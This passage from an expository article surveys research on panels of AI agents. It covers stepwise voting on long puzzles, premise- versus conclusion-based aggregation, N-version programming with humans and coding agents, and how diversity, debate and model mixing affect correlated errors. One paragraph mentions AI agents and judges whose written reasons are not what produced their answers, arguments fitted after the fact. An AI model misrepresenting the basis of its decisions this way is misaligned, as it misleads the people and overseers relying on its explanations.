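The formula assumes that the right answer is the model's most probable one at every step. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at a single step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 2%. The whole chain can't succeed more often than that step does, however reliable the other million steps are.

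The Hanoi run came close to this. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But the replies gave the resulting position differently, and the voting rule required an exact match, so the software split the votes for this shared mistake among rival answers.

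In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the method fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of pieces on a line. With n pieces in each block, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting with a lead of three solved 76% of runs with 11 pieces in each block, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though a puzzle with 13 takes only 195 moves.

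To fix this, they had the model plan eight moves ahead, so that a wrong move might lead to a visible contradiction. The software also combined plans that started from the current and previous positions. With these changes, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 pieces in each block. To save money, the software looked ahead only when several quick answers to a step disagreed, so a mistake that all the answers shared still went unchecked.

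### How far this resembles voting on premises

Step-by-step voting closely resembles the premise-based procedure. The panel settles each step, treats the result as fixed, and derives the outcome without voting on it. In the conclusion-based equivalent, each agent would solve the whole puzzle alone, and the panel would then compare complete solutions. An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,048,575 moves correctly about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts, so there would almost certainly be no right answers to count. With that many steps, List's threshold becomes extreme, and a majority of separate solutions would be right only if each agent erred less than about once in 1.5 million moves.

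Unlike with most questions, agents working on the puzzle all agree on what to decide next, because the rules define a step and the previous vote sets everyone's starting position. Meyerson and colleagues also had agents propose and vote on ways to split up a multiplication problem. This reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers, but there are few ways to split an arithmetic problem that leave part of it out.

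Reasoning Consensus has no fixed agenda of propositions to vote on. Its software identifies and matches steps after the arguments are written. Volunteers who checked pairs of merged steps judged that 83% meant the same thing. The method also differs from a court's vote because silence is ambiguous. A judge who rejects a premise votes no, but a premise may be missing from an argument because it was rejected, taken for granted or not needed. The final weight includes the share of arguments that reached each answer, so the method is also partly conclusion-based. Yang and colleagues' audit resembles neither procedure, because a single auditor decides each disputed point.

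A deeper problem is that an agent's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in the steps of 36.9% of runs where research agents reached the right answer. Some of those errors may have been harmless, but a vote on the steps would have counted them all. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that decide cases on one basis and justify them on another, and suggests that a democracy would probably not accept them. If an agent picks its answer first and then writes an argument to fit, its "votes" on the premises only repeat its vote on the conclusion.

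Combining reasons has a clearer purpose when each agent knows something the others do not. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) had agents with different roles make labeled moves, such as proposing, challenging or connecting ideas, then reach a decision and record any dissent. The method scored highest on tasks that required combining partial information (9.56, against 5.39 on routine decisions). Overall, though, a single agent scored better and used about 1/62 of the tokens.

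### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the discursive dilemma in panels of language models. The studies above measure whether combining steps improves answers, not how often majority judgments contradict each other or which procedure is right when they do. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, lists logical coherence as a standard separate from accuracy and independence.

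A direct test would need cases with a fixed set of premises and a known answer to each. Contract disputes would work, with one question about whether the contract is valid and another about whether it was breached. Tax decisions would also work. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) already divides a sales-tax decision into five linked questions, including which country's rules apply and whether the sale is exempt.

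Every agent would answer yes or no to each premise and to the conclusion. Researchers should ask these questions separately in some runs and together in others, to show whether stating the premises changes the conclusion. They could also tell an agent that the correct answer to one premise is the opposite of the one it gave. If the agent kept its conclusion when the rule required a different one, its stated premises were probably not guiding its answer.

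If the conclusion requires both premises and every agent is consistent, any agent who accepts the conclusion also accepts both premises. A majority for the conclusion is therefore also a majority for each premise, so premise-based voting can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. The two procedures disagree only when each premise has majority support but the conclusion does not. If the conclusion is true in more than half of those cases, premise-based voting is more accurate.

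If three independent agents each judge a premise correctly 80% of the time, and each premise is equally likely to be true or false, the number should be 64%. Such contradictions would occur in only 3.8% of cases, so collecting 100 would take about 2,600 cases. Contradictions would be more frequent in harder cases.

The experiment should include both panels of copies of one model and panels of different models, and compare each panel's rate of contradictions with the rate expected from independent agents of the same accuracy. A low rate could mean that the agents reason well or that they share a mistake about one premise. If they share a mistake, the two procedures would agree and both could be wrong. Checking the agents' judgments against the answer key for each premise would show which explanation was correct.

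## Whether diversity can be engineered

A panel whose members share a mistake can agree and still be wrong. The obvious remedy is to build the panel from agents that differ. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed, with *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority output.

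### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The answer mattered for systems already in use, such as the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers had also proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that both were right wherever they agreed.

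In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

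About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not prevented them from sharing misconceptions. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

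*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran 23 models between them, and each model had to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

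The counts in the paper imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so nearly all the joint failures came from one group of programs. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues blame most of the errors on weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry, which a clearer specification might not have prevented.

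Programs written in different languages, such as Pascal and Rust, share hardly any code, but they often failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different coding agents helped only a little. Among pairs where both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agents failed on identical inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent.

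Voting did reduce failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average majority of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the same counts imply a drop from about 173 failures to about 123.

### What spread is worth

For numerical estimates, simple algebra shows how much diversity contributes. Suppose N agents estimate a true value y, their estimates are x₁ to x_N, and the average of the estimates is x̄. Then

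$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This follows from writing each error x_i − y as (x_i − x̄) + (x̄ − y), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the deviations x_i − x̄ sum to zero.

Suppose the true value is 20 and the estimates are 17, 20 and 26. Their average is 21, which has a squared error of 1. The squared errors of the individual estimates are 9, 0 and 36, which average 15. Their squared distances from 21 are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The difference, 15 − 14 = 1, equals the squared error of the average.

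Replacing the agent that said 17 with one that says 35 makes the panel far more diverse, raising the spread from 14 to 38. But it also raises the members' average squared error from 15 to 87, so the squared error of the panel's average rises from 1 to 49. Adding a weaker member improves the panel's average only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' average squared error.

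Votes have no equally simple identity, but they involve the same trade-off. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate on a hard benchmark and 2 points less on an easier mix, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

### Sampling temperature and prompts

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more varied but gives it no new information, so a mistake the model is very likely to make usually remains. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on estimating weights from photographs of 100 people and 100 small objects. Each model was sampled 15 times at each of five temperatures, giving 225 estimates per photograph. The median of those estimates was not significantly better than the median of the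 three models' estimates at temperature zero.

Using different models seemed to help more. For one photograph, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the true weight than any one model's typical estimate. Across all tasks, the three-model median beat 68% of individual estimates. This result is weaker than it looks, because the median of any set of estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of them.

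Rewording a prompt can change how a model approaches a question, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, using three prompting strategies. They calculated how much a majority vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

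Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that improvement and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups whose programs all came from one model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompting strategy. The gain was small in practice, since even groups of five raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. The comparison treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure, so some of the shortfall may be due to tests that are hard for all the programs.

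Giving an agent a *persona*, such as an expert role, also changes its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues gave their legal agents expert roles but also had them debate, so their results don't isolate the effect of the roles.

### Different models and different training

Mixing models can change which mistakes the panel makes, because the models were trained differently, but it often adds weaker members too. Li and co-authors made this objection in 2025 to *mixture of agents*, a method in which one model reads replies from several others and writes the final answer. According to Chen's summary, they found that repeated samples from the single best model often beat a mixture, and that mixing helps only when the members are of similar quality.

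Chen tested mixing models under that condition. One panel sampled the best model repeatedly, and its errors had a correlation of 0.80. The other used six different models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.42. By the formula for effective votes, three replies are worth about 1.2 independent votes in the first panel and 1.6 in the second. With three replies each, the mixed panel was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen divided the samples in 60 different ways, and the mixed panel was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points.

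On MATH-500, the correlation between different models was higher (0.59), and the mixed panel's lead was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Chen's result is compatible with that of Li and co-authors. In both cases, mixing models lowers the correlation, but it avoids a large drop in average accuracy only when the models are of similar quality.

A lower correlation does not guarantee much less false agreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families reduced correlation but barely changed false agreement.

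Developers could also train models to differ, though the evidence that this would work is indirect. Goel and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, and their results suggest that the later stages of training may make models more alike.

### Choosing members that complement each other

If choosing members by accuracy or diversity can mislead, a designer can instead choose them by how much they improve the group's answer. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. The researchers combined eight models with five prompts to get 40 possible members. Most methods chose five of these, and another model, the *summarizer*, wrote the final answer from their replies. The researchers chose members using 400 questions with known answers and tested them on other questions.

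Their most thorough method builds the panel one member at a time, always adding the model that most improves the summarizer's accuracy.

| How the members were chosen | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the prompts of the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| The five most accurate members | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| The members that disagreed most, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
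| The members that most helped the summarizer | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| All 40 members | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

AIME here is a five-option version of the competition problems, and CLadder tests reasoning about cause and effect. Choosing by accuracy failed badly on AIME, while choosing by disagreement did worst of these methods on the other two benchmarks. Choosing by complementarity was much more dependable, though not always best. On MMLU-Pro, the five most accurate members did slightly better, and so did two complementarity methods that take less work to set up, which reached 75.5% and 76.5%. Setting up the thorough method takes 16,000 calls to the summarizer as well as the 400 known answers.

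To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the five replies to each AIME question were right. Five replies from one model were often nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Panels chosen by disagreement gave two or three right replies on many questions, which may be too few for the summarizer to choose the right answer. The complementary panels fell in between.

The paper also constructs a case in which the two most useful members are each right only half the time on a yes-or-no question and rarely disagree. But the summarizer's own information gives the wrong answer exactly when these two disagree. A summarizer that knows this will always be right, while with any other pair it can be right at most 90% of the time. Choosing members by accuracy or by disagreement would miss this pair, because it is useful for showing when the summarizer's own information is wrong.

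### Diverse first answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried starting debates with more varied answers, because a debate can't spread a right answer that no agent gives. They sampled ten answers from one model and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

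Selecting the most varied samples for a debate also discards evidence of how often each answer appeared. If six of ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong answer, a vote among all ten would easily pick the right answer. But the five most varied samples contain each answer once, so the right answer starts the debate with no more support than any wrong one.

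Zhu and colleagues' second change gives agents a better way to distinguish between the answers by having each agent report its confidence from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards the agents for being right and for confidence scores that match how often they are right. The agents also learn to use each other's scores.

In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer doesn't change on average. Giving more weight to confident agents' answers breaks this symmetry. In the earlier example, the agents started with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If the agents that answered correctly were more confident, and their answers therefore counted one and a half times as much as wrong ones, the average belief would rise to about 0.65 after one round. If agents were more confident when they were wrong, the average would fall.

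The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Diverse first answers made debate much better for Qwen, but with that change alone, debate was only slightly better than a plain vote overall and did worse in 5 of 16 comparisons. With both changes, debate beat the vote in all 16. However, the vote used only five samples, all from untrained models, while the diverse debates began with ten. A fairer test would compare the debate with a vote of ten samples from the trained model. The debate's advantage extends to the two benchmarks left out of the training, where it scored 1 to 6 points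 higher than the vote.

Variety in ordinary debates was also a weak predictor of success. The correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain from debating was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With more than 26,000 debates, these correlations are statistically significant, but they explain less than 1% of the variation in gains.

### Asking the question in another form

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on how the options are presented, so asking again in another form may reveal which answers are fragile. *RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to two panels of five models on seven benchmarks. Each panel first combined the probabilities that its models gave to the options. If three or fewer models agreed, the models answered the question again in two new forms, one with only the two leading options and one with all the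 options in reverse order. The final answer combined the old and new probabilities.

Accuracy rose from 80.31% to 81.51% for the panel of smaller models and from 86.67% to 87.46% for the panel of larger ones. Sampling two more answers to the original question instead gave 80.47% and 87.13%, so the new forms raised accuracy more than repetition did. In the smaller panel, a model's original answer to a disputed question was right 60.5% of the time when the model kept that answer in both new forms, and 20.3% of the time when it changed its answer in both.

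Asking the questions in new forms corrected only a handful of the two panels' about 280 unanimous wrong answers. The method normally skips unanimous questions, but Xiong and colleagues also applied it to them as a test. The smaller panel was unanimous on 3,338 questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 95.5% to 95.6%. The larger panel was unanimous on 4,200, and its accuracy stayed at 96.8%.

### Three meanings of diversity

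Agents can write different text and still fail on the same questions, as the programs in different languages did. They can also have less correlated errors and still give the same wrong answer on the questions that all of them miss. Someone who wants to trust agreement needs less false agreement, but few of these studies measured it:

| Study | Variety of text or answers | Error correlation or joint failures | False agreement |
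|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ron and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Chen, panels of similar quality | No | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talebirad and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Gorbett and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues' entry is "partly" because they counted correct answers to each question but did not report a correlation. The programming studies recorded when programs failed together but not whether their wrong outputs matched. Only two studies, by Xiong and colleagues and by Gorbett and colleagues, measured false agreement, and both found that it hardly changed. They tested only new forms of the question and models from different families, so other interventions might reduce it more.

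### Independent models and independent evidence

Most of these interventions change the agents but leave them with the same evidence. A designer can also give agents different documents, measurements or tools. Liu, Wang and Shi did this in their city-council study, where each copy of the model made some errors that the others avoided.

Giving agents more information can make their estimates more accurate without making them more independent. When Talebirad and colleagues asked their three models to estimate prices from product photographs, adding the product's title cut the error of the median estimate from 88% to 45%. But every model received the same title, so a misleading one could have skewed all their estimates.

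The choice between adding models and adding sources depends on where mistakes are most likely to arise. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even starting odds, and agents answer it by reading web pages. The pages err independently, and different models misread them independently. A single model that reads three pages either reads them all correctly or misreads them all. The table shows how often three matching answers are right:

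| | Pages right 80% of the time, models read correctly 95% | Pages right 99% of the time, models read correctly 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, same page | 80% | 97% |
| One model, three pages | 94% | 80% |
| Three models, one page each | 97% | 98% |

In the first column, even a hundred models that read the same page and agreed would be right only 80% of the time, because they could not correct the page's errors. In the second column, more pages do not help if the model misreads all of them. The pages also have to come from separate sources, so three news sites that copied one press release count as a single page.

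Using different tools works the same way. If one agent does a calculation itself and another runs a program, an arithmetic slip by the first will not affect the second. But if both misread the question, the program will still calculate the wrong thing.

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers make backup systems differ deliberately instead of leaving the differences to chance. They look for specific causes that could disable every backup at once, then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. For a panel of AI agents, that means first identifying what could mislead all of them, such as a shared document or an ambiguous question, and then deciding what to vary.
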